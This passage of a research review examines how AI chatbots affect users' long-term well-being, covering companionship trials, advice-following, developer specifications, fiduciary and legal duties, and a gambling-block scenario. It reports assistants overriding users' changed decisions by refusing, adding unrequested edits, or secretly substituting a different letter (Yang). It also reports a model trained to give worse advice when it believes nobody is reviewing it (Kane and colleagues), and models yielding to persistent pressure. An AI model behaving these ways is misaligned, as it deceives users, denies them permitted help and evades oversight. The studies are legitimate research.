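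The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the chatbot, from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent completed the study. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered further questions a month later. The table compares the warm and cold versions in the four-week group. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

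| Measure | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no detectable difference) |

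The gap in engagement between the warm and cold versions shrank because people tired of the warm ones and grew to like the cold ones. A developer who relied on ratings of the first conversation would overestimate the warm versions' lasting advantage almost threefold. People liked moderately warm versions best and became most attached to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already close to that level of warmth.

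Participants enjoyed the warm versions less over time, while their sadness at the end of conversations grew. This resembles the separation of wanting from liking that Berridge and Robinson found with drugs. For 23 per cent of participants, sadness rose while enjoyment fell. Random variation alone would produce this pattern in some people, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

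People assigned to a warm version of the chatbot ended the study wanting more AI companionship but were no healthier, so their increased demand is poor evidence that the companionship was good for them. The study doesn't show that anyone became addicted, however. Feeling sad when a conversation ends is different from being unable to end it, and sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The researchers also set the length of the sessions, so they couldn't observe whether people would talk for longer than they had meant to.

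Emotional conversations had a similar pattern. They were more engaging than political ones at first, but the advantage faded. After a month, people who had them were in slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who had discussed politics. When Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one conversation, the political group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. This comparison is weaker, because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people between the two studies, but it suggests that the emotional conversations did no direct harm and instead took up time that participants could have used better.

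Once people are attached to a warm chatbot, making it colder can hurt them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and the share of negative posts in its forum rose from 13 to 38 per cent. In 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly less flattering than the model before it, and the share of negative posts in the ChatGPT forum rose from 20 to 33 per cent. Some users wrote as if they had lost a partner or friend. People who post in such forums are probably more attached than most, and their grief doesn't show that the earlier version was good for them. But a company that corrects an indulgent chatbot should expect the change to hurt some users.

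### The ChatGPT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial alongside their analysis of ChatGPT logs and let participants talk for as long as they liked. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and received $100 for completing the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

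Participants completed questionnaires on four outcomes: loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Most scored low on emotional dependence and problematic use. After one week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence than those who typed, and they were slightly less lonely. If an engaging design made people dependent, the engaging voice should have had the worst results. But the engaging voice led people to use the chatbot for longer, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm the voice did by increasing use, so this result can't show that the voice was safer overall.

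People who had personal conversations were lonelier than those who chose their own topics, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, but scored 0.06 points lower on dependence. Differences this small would be hard to notice in daily life.

The clearest pattern was that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the trial randomly assigned voices and topics, while participants chose how long to talk, so it can't establish what longer use does. Someone who had just lost a friend, for example, might have talked more because she was lonely. Average loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain the changes.

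Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers asked for, and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes. We can learn little from the trial about people who talk to a chatbot for hours at night. Researchers could study them by offering a random subset of heavy users a limit on the next day's use, as Allcott and colleagues did with phones, and recording who accepted it and how they felt a month later.

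### Following advice without feeling better

Even if an assistant's companionship does little for people, good advice from it might still serve their long-term interests. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95 per cent of all participants returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done and how they were.

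People who had discussed a personal problem were more likely to say they had followed the advice (75.6 per cent) than those in the hobby group (59.5 per cent). Giving the model personal details about the user raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. More than 60 per cent followed the advice even when the problem was severe or the recommended step was big.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one measure of well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on this measure than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. The people who followed advice may already have been more ready to change their lives.

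Talking about a problem with GPT-4o did no more for well-being than talking about hobbies. The study had no group that didn't use a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation was better than none. A broad measure taken after two or three weeks could also miss the benefit of finally booking a medical appointment. The researchers' software flagged and replaced harmful messages before participants saw them, and a later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages. The results don't show that the advice favoured impulses, but they do show that asking people whether they followed it, or how they felt right afterwards, is a poor way to find out whether it helped. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised people's mood more than writing in a journal did, but left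 open whether the effect lasts.

People may also overstate how far they follow advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants a real decision about donating money, which some discussed with a chatbot, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants considered the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups. This doesn't contradict Luettgau and colleagues, since a single donation is a different kind of decision from changing jobs, but their figure of 75 per cent rests entirely on what people said they had done.

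### Does the assistant hold to the long-term goal?

Researchers can also test the assistants directly, by describing a conflict between a goal and a temptation and recording which one the model supports. Kelley and Riedl (2026) built 250 such scenarios for *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*. In one, the user wants to avoid injury but prefers extreme workouts to gradual training. The open model Qwen3 235B first argued for the user's goal. A second copy played the user and objected ten times, and a different model judged whether each of the first copy's replies still supported the goal.

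Each round of objections multiplied the odds that the model sided with the user's immediate preference by about 1.4. At that rate, a model with a 10 per cent chance of siding with the preference in one round would have a 72 per cent chance nine rounds later. Objections based on the user's personal experience made the odds about 4.6 times as high as generic objections did. A smoker who wanted permission for one cigarette would therefore be more likely to get it if she kept asking and said she had had a terrible week.

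Knowing about the user doesn't always make a model more compliant. When Kelley and Riedl gave nine models ordinary requests for personal advice, adding a profile of the user made most of them more willing to challenge how she had described her problem. The ten-round test also doesn't account for users who change their minds. Its designers decided in advance which wish was the real goal, and language models played both sides of the conversation. A real person who gave ten good reasons for preferring something else might have changed her mind, and the assistant would then be right to give way.

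A model can also pass such tests and still favour the impulse in other circumstances. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to behave this way. When its instructions indicated that nobody would review its replies, it recommended a tempting option over a clearly better long-term one, with a feel-good justification. Otherwise it gave sensible advice. They trained a second model to give sensible advice in every case.

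The researchers then tried ten standard tricks for bringing out hidden behaviour, with 100 replies for each, but the two models gave bad advice at indistinguishable rates. A difference appeared when the researchers briefly trained both models on 450 examples of the bad advice, changing only a small fraction of each model's parameters. The model with the hidden tendency picked up the bad advice faster. An auditor can use this method only if they know which behaviour to look for and can retrain the model. The experiment also doesn't measure how often ordinary assistants recommend the gratifying option, since the researchers put the tendency there themselves. But it gives developers a reason to distrust a clean result from a few hundred test questions.

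*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that ordinary models often encouraged healthy ways of coping with distress. In the same emotional conversations, they did poorly on some criteria for avoiding prolonging the conversation, encouraging secrecy or claiming to understand the user as nobody else could. A reply can therefore recommend calling a friend and still give the user a reason to keep chatting. The tests used the models' developer interfaces, so finished products may behave differently.

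### Collecting feedback after the consequences

If ratings reward indulgence because people give them too early, developers could collect them later. Waiting for real consequences is slow, however, so *RLHS* (2025), whose title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes simulating them. The method works roughly as follows:

1. The assistant advises a user who has a decision to make.
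2. The user decides what to do in light of the advice.
3. A simulation works out what happens next.
4. An evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the advice.
5. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings in the usual way.

Suppose the smoker asks whether one cigarette would matter. If she rated the replies immediately, she might give reassurance an 8 and a reminder of her quitting date a 6, so ordinary training would favour reassurance. If she first learned that the cigarette had led to a packet by Sunday, she might give reassurance a 3 and the reminder a 7, and the assistant would learn to remind her. The training procedure is the same in both cases, but in the second she knows the outcome when she rates the replies.

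*RLHS* tested the method in simulations of three tasks in which an assistant acts as a consultant, and in experiments with people. Compared with training on immediate feedback, the method significantly improved outcomes for users with little loss of satisfaction, which remained high. Training on one task also improved results on others. This is the most direct evidence that some of the harm comes from the timing of developers' requests for approval.

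It is less clear that the method would work for addiction. A consultant's bad advice often has one identifiable consequence, such as an unsuitable purchase. A cigarette tonight may do no visible harm by tomorrow, because the harm comes through the habit and arrives years later. If the simulation ended the next morning, feedback given in hindsight would favour the cigarette. The paper acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold in several stages. The simulation could also be wrong about people, as the two models that played heroin users were.

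Following up with real users would avoid simulation errors, but it takes time. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for an optional mode that serves long-term well-being, notes that feedback becomes sparser and noisier the longer a developer waits for it. The assistant may also have changed the user by the time they give a rating, as with the participants in the study by Kirk and colleagues who came to want more AI companionship. Ratings made in hindsight are most useful when the assistant could affect the outcome but not the user's standard for judging it.

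### When the past overrides the present

An assistant trained to protect a user's long-term goals could make the opposite mistake and hold her to a goal she has given up. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Wei Yang (2026) collected 118 public reports of AI systems that resisted users' requests or, in some cases, kept to earlier ones. In one report, a user asked for a final image prompt. The assistant refused and called the requests procrastination, because the user had already announced several final attempts that day. It may have been right, but nobody had asked it to watch for procrastination.

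Yang then deliberately created such conflicts with six models. Each model spent ten rounds discussing a business decision with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. The executive then changed their mind and asked for a message carrying out the new decision, such as an offer to take the employee back. The models wrote the message in 197 of 270 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of its 45 conversations, while GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. Without any earlier discussion, the five models Yang tested wrote all 130 requested messages, so the earlier discussion must have caused the resistance.

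More than a third of the messages the model wrote for the executive contained changes nobody had asked for, such as added apologies. In another scenario, a founder decided during the conversation to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 replies. It withheld the email in 45 and wrote one announcing a pause or delay in the other 36.

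To see how people respond, Yang ran an experiment with 360 American adults. Each played an investor who had helped promote a start-up and then decided to withdraw. The participants asked an assistant for a letter cancelling the investment, and the assistant followed a script that differed between randomly assigned groups.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension instead | Sent nothing |
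|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the user's earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Questioned the decision without citing them | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether the user wanted to hear its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted, citing the earlier conversation | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment, without saying so | 12% | 75% | 13% |

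When the assistant openly resisted, it stopped many people from sending a letter, but everyone who did send one sent the letter they had asked for. When it secretly substituted a different decision, three quarters of people sent that decision. They could read the whole letter before sending it, yet they rated this assistant as no more inclined to question them than the one that simply obeyed. Eleven of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

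The other 34 said they now preferred to suspend, and the letter may have persuaded some of them. But many participants weren't firmly committed to cancelling. Even when the assistant did as they asked, 43 per cent later said they would rather suspend, compared with 70 per cent after the substitution. Participants had none of their own money at stake, and the experiment covered only one kind of decision. Yang also excluded 125 people who took part during a technical problem, though including them gave similar results. In the experiments with models, the simulated executive never explained the change of mind, and a model might resist less if the user gave a reason.

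These results make it risky for an assistant to act on the goals it remembers a user having. If someone trying to quit smoking asks it to order cigarettes, it could remind her of her quitting date and let her decide. If it ordered nicotine patches instead without telling her, it might serve a goal she still holds, but it would do the same after she had sincerely given up that goal. Even an open reminder has a drawback, since merely offering a view led many of Yang's participants to send nothing.

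In one of the reports that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant refused because of the earlier instruction, and the programmer was delighted. Like the bartender whose customer had asked her not to serve her, the assistant was doing what the user had requested in advance.

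## Rules and designs meant to protect long-term interests

When a user asks an assistant for something she had earlier asked it to withhold, its response depends partly on how its developer trained it. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should behave. Researchers have proposed stricter standards, and courts and legislatures have begun to impose some of their own. These texts show what people have promised, proposed or required, but not whether users get closer to what they want.

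### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith list five things Claude should attend to when it helps someone: what she wants right now, her deeper goals, standards she hasn't mentioned, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her well-being, which includes her "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests.

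Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they value the friendship and not out of compulsion. It accepts users relying on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills.

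The constitution puts the reflective preference first for reliance, but gives more weight to what a person decides now when the decision is about her own life. If she chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect her choice. If a smoker asked for help ordering cigarettes, Claude would presumably express concern and then help. Askell and Carlsmith don't give a formula for weighing well-being against autonomy. They prefer judgement to strict rules because rules can't cover every situation, and they accept that this makes Claude less predictable.

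OpenAI relies more on a ranking of instructions. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". Nobody can override the document's root-level rules. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions and guidelines that context can override. In the December 2025 text, an instruction stops applying once a later message at the same level contradicts it. When a user's requests conflict, this rule favours the latest one, but the assistant should also consider the intent behind them.

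OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This leaves OpenAI to decide which time is beneficial, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows why it can't tell from session length alone. OpenAI also treats avoiding sycophancy as a default that users can change, so the smoker could ask for a more flattering assistant when flattery would harm her most.

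Emotional reliance is an exception. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in October 2025 the company added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages replies that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. In August 2026, OpenAI added guidance on how the assistant should relate to teenagers.

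The two companies therefore protect different things. Suppose a widow has thought carefully about her nightly conversations with a chatbot and wants them to be her main source of comfort. Anthropic's test is whether she would endorse this reliance after reflecting on it, and perhaps she would. OpenAI's rule protects her ties to other people whatever she prefers, so a model that followed it should avoid encouraging the reliance. OpenAI's rule is harder for a user to argue away in a weak moment, but it is also less able to accommodate someone whose considered wishes are unusual.

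Neither company claims that its models always behave as described. OpenAI says the Model Spec is partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These averages cover the whole document, so they don't show how often the models follow the section on real-world ties. In Yang's experiment with executives who had changed their minds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely wrote the requested message. That is hard to reconcile with respect for users' decisions, though the decision also affected an employee.

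### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues think promises about tone are not enough if developers still train models on immediate approval. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they proposed that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode optimised for long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and ordinary training would remain the default for tasks such as coding and summarising.

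In this mode, the user chooses a role for the assistant. A concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. If a smoker asked for cigarettes, the concierge would order them, while the coach might first remind her of her quitting date. The coach would have to give a brief reason based on her stated goals or on evidence. She could still overrule it, change the goal or switch roles.

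The developer would judge the mode by asking consenting users, days or weeks after the conversation, about regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. Anderson and colleagues suggest using these follow-ups first to evaluate the assistant and then, once researchers have validated them, to train it.

They illustrate the training problem with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably busy does no harm, but weeks of such replies may keep her from facing the truth. A developer could train against this in three ways, from cheapest to most expensive:

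- **Score single replies** for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping her to tolerate uncertainty.
- **Predict the outcome** of a conversation from its early part, and reward replies that improve the prediction.
- **Compare whole conversations** by how people feel about them later, and prefer those that lead to less regret.

The first depends on psychologists having chosen the right features, and the second on accurate predictions. The third measures regret most directly, but it needs many people to keep answering questions, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

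Critics may object that any such mode imposes a contested view of the good life. Anderson and colleagues reply that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and say that auditors should check these too. Giving users this control answers the charge of paternalism but makes the mode less effective for the people it is meant to help. If switching roles takes effect at once, a smoker who chose the coach at noon can switch back to the concierge at eight. Naive users, who don't expect to need a coach, may never choose one.

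Another objection is that follow-ups could become surveillance. The proposed mode would also detect patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance, which requires a record of past conversations. Anderson and colleagues want data collection to be minimal and voluntary. They point out that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives, and nobody audits the results.

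### Duties of loyalty

A company that sells a well-being mode may still earn more when people use it longer. To deal with similar conflicts of interest between advisers and clients, the law has long required fiduciaries, such as trustees, lawyers and doctors, to act with loyalty and care towards the people they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes how designers could build AI systems that meet these duties where the systems' operators have them.

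They give two reasons for the duties. People who entrust their bodies or money to an expert are vulnerable to her, and they can't write a contract that covers everything she might do. Both reasons apply to many digital services. Most users don't read the terms they accept, and software trained to maximise clicks could learn to present those terms in whatever way gets the most users to agree without understanding them.

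In Benthall and Shekman's procedure, a designer first identifies where the system will operate and whom it will serve. The designer then assesses those people's best interests, combines them where they conflict, and makes the system loyal to the result. The designer must also exercise care, which means following good professional practice. Benthall and Shekman also list duties that other researchers have proposed for AI assistants, including avoiding conflicts of interest, being open about what the system optimises, and asking the user for input when appropriate.

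Loyalty to someone's best interests requires an idea of what those interests are. Trustees have the prudent investor rule, which ties their duty of care to an accepted theory of how to manage a portfolio. There is no comparable theory of how often a person should gamble. A fiduciary assistant might therefore impose its operator's guess about what is good for the user, or treat following every request as loyalty.

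A court enforcing fiduciary duties can recognise some disloyalty without knowing what is best for the user. If a casino paid an assistant's operator a commission each time the assistant lifted a gambling block, the operator would have a conflict of interest whether or not the user had changed her mind. The court can also review conduct afterwards, so nobody has to specify every right answer in advance. Fiduciary duties are better suited to stopping a company from profiting from a user's lapse than to identifying when a user has lapsed.

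### Limits on changing what people want

A loyal assistant could still change its user's preferences a great deal while trying to help her. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems inevitably influence what people want, so designers should limit how they do it. They propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the system should not deepen conflict between a person's immediate wants and her longer-term commitments.
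- **Reflective endorsement:** looking back, she should not reject the course her life has taken with the system.
- **Bounded influence:** the system should not move her preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

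The second constraint uses the preferences she has at the end, which the system may have shaped. A chatbot that made her love being dependent could pass. The third is meant to limit this. It compares her expected preferences under the system with those she would have under some baseline, such as no intervention. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at time *t*, the system must satisfy

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*

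where *B* limits the total influence and δ limits the influence at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on speed, but as written it limits how far she is from the baseline, and would allow her to move the whole distance in one step.

When the baseline includes an addiction, the constraint counts reducing it the same as worsening it. Suppose a woman wants to gamble five times a week and would go on wanting this if left alone. Over three weeks, a helpful assistant lowers the number to 4, then 3, then 2. The distances from the baseline are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. A casino's recommender that raised the number to 6, 7 and 8 would also score 6, so if the limit *B* were 5, the constraint would forbid both.

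Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient in cases such as addiction, where preserving a person's agency may require intervention. They allow other baselines, such as a human tutor for a teaching system. For the gambler, a designer might use a good counsellor. If the counsellor would have brought her to 4, 3 and 2, the assistant scores 0 and the casino scores 2 + 4 + 6 = 12. The formula now distinguishes the assistant from the casino, but only because the designer decided that wanting to gamble less was an improvement. Kanwal and Tran accept that their framework needs such value judgements and aim to make them explicit.

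Fiduciary duties and constructive alignment would catch different failures. A casino's assistant that took a commission while barely changing what a gambler wants would breach its duty of loyalty but stay within constructive alignment's limits on influence. An assistant with no commercial interest could act out of concern for the gambler and still exceed those limits by talking her into a way of life she would once have rejected.

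### What the law requires

So far, the law has concentrated on features that make products hard to stop using. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. The plaintiff, a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Her lawyers based the case on the design of the apps rather than the posts on them, because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post. Both companies said they would appeal.

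The case was a test for many similar claims, but its verdict doesn't bind other juries. The verdict is also limited evidence about addiction, because the jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person, not how often the same features harm others.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the act. The Commission pointed to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, and considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested changes such as effective breaks, including at night. TikTok disputed the finding, which doesn't decide the outcome of the case.

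The EU's AI Act bans some systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Weak willpower isn't on the list, though a separate ban on manipulative techniques might cover some attempts to exploit it.

Two American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least once every three hours of continued use that they aren't talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder and a suggestion to take a break for users the operator knows are minors. Both laws require procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

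A woman who talks to a chatbot for 90 minutes every night, long past the time she meant to stop, would never see the three-hour reminder. Someone who had planned a long conversation would see it without needing it. Fixed intervals are easy to enforce because an inspector can check them without knowing what the user wanted. Requiring chatbots to honour limits that users set for themselves would come closer to protecting users' reflective preferences, but regulators would have to decide when a user may cancel a limit.

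### A gambling block at midnight

Suppose a woman who has been losing money asks her assistant on Sunday afternoon to block gambling sites for three months. At midnight on Thursday, she begs it to unblock them. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may really have changed her mind. The assistant could refuse, comply, apply a delay she agreed to on Sunday, or ask for her reasons.

| Response | What it assumes about her | What happens if she has really changed her mind |
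|---|---|---|
| Refuse until the three months are over | Nothing she learns or decides before then should count | She stays locked out for months, held to a wish she no longer has |
| Unblock the sites at once | Her latest request is what she wants on reflection | She gets what she wants |
| Unblock them after a delay fixed in advance | A real change of mind will outlast the delay | She waits, and misses any bet that couldn't wait |
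| Ask for reasons and decide | She can explain a real change of mind, and the assistant can recognise one | She may explain it badly, or resent having to justify a legal choice |

If she has changed her mind, any response other than complying fails her, though complying makes the block useless against the craving she asked for help with. The Model Spec's rule about later messages seems to favour complying. But if she told the assistant on Sunday to ignore her pleas, this is exactly the kind of request she meant.

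Kelley and Riedl's tests suggest that asking for reasons would reward persistence and personal stories, even though it seems respectful. The conversation could also harm her. If Holton is right about resolutions, inviting her to reconsider while she craves a bet could let the craving distort her answer.

A delay before unblocking gambling sites can distinguish a user's temptation from a change of mind without anyone having to judge her reasons. Suppose an evening's gambling gives her 6 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of harm later, and she is present-biased, giving future pleasure and harm half weight (β = 0.5). At midnight, gambling now is worth 6 − 5 = +1 to her, so she wants the sites unblocked. If they can be unblocked only on a later day, both the pleasure and the harm are in the future, so gambling is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 and she has no reason to ask. Now suppose she has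 changed her mind and decided to bet only small sums, which reduces the harm to 4. Gambling on a later day is then worth 0.5 × (6 − 4) = +1, so she asks and is willing to wait.

Both the length of the delay and the hour it ends matter. A 24-hour delay that began at midnight would end at midnight, when she might be craving a bet again. The assistant could propose on Sunday that any delay end at the first noon at least 24 hours after her request. If she asked at midnight on Thursday, the delay would end at noon on Saturday. The sites should stay blocked unless she then confirms that she still wants them unblocked. Someone in Bernheim and Rangel's hot mode might ask at midnight however long the delay is, and requiring confirmation gives her a chance to let the request lapse.

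The blocking software should run the timer, and the assistant should be unable to shorten it, so that pleading can't persuade it to end the block early. At midnight, the assistant would tell her when she could use the sites again and offer to talk about something else or help her reach someone she trusts. It shouldn't pretend that a technical fault is keeping the sites blocked. Askell and Carlsmith rule out that kind of deception, and she couldn't sensibly agree to another block if she suspected it had lied to her during the last one.

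Some urgent requests don't require lifting the block. If she needs to withdraw money from a betting account before a deadline, the software could open the withdrawal page and keep the betting pages blocked. She and the assistant should agree on such exceptions on Sunday, because a tempted person could easily invent one at midnight. If she confirms on Saturday, the assistant should unblock the sites without a lecture, though it could offer a cap on deposits.

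If she never agreed to a delay, the assistant has much weaker grounds for imposing one. She may have wanted a block she could remove whenever she liked. The assistant could remind her once of what she asked for on Sunday and offer to wait until morning, but if she still insists, it should comply. Complying would fail her if she is only craving a bet, which is a good reason for the assistant to ask her about early removal when setting up the block.

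Even with the agreed delay, she can still use another device. If her craving lasts until noon on Saturday, she will confirm the request and the software will unblock the sites, just as it would if she had changed her mind. A longer delay would outlast more cravings but would also make people who had changed their minds wait longer, so she should choose the length herself on Sunday.
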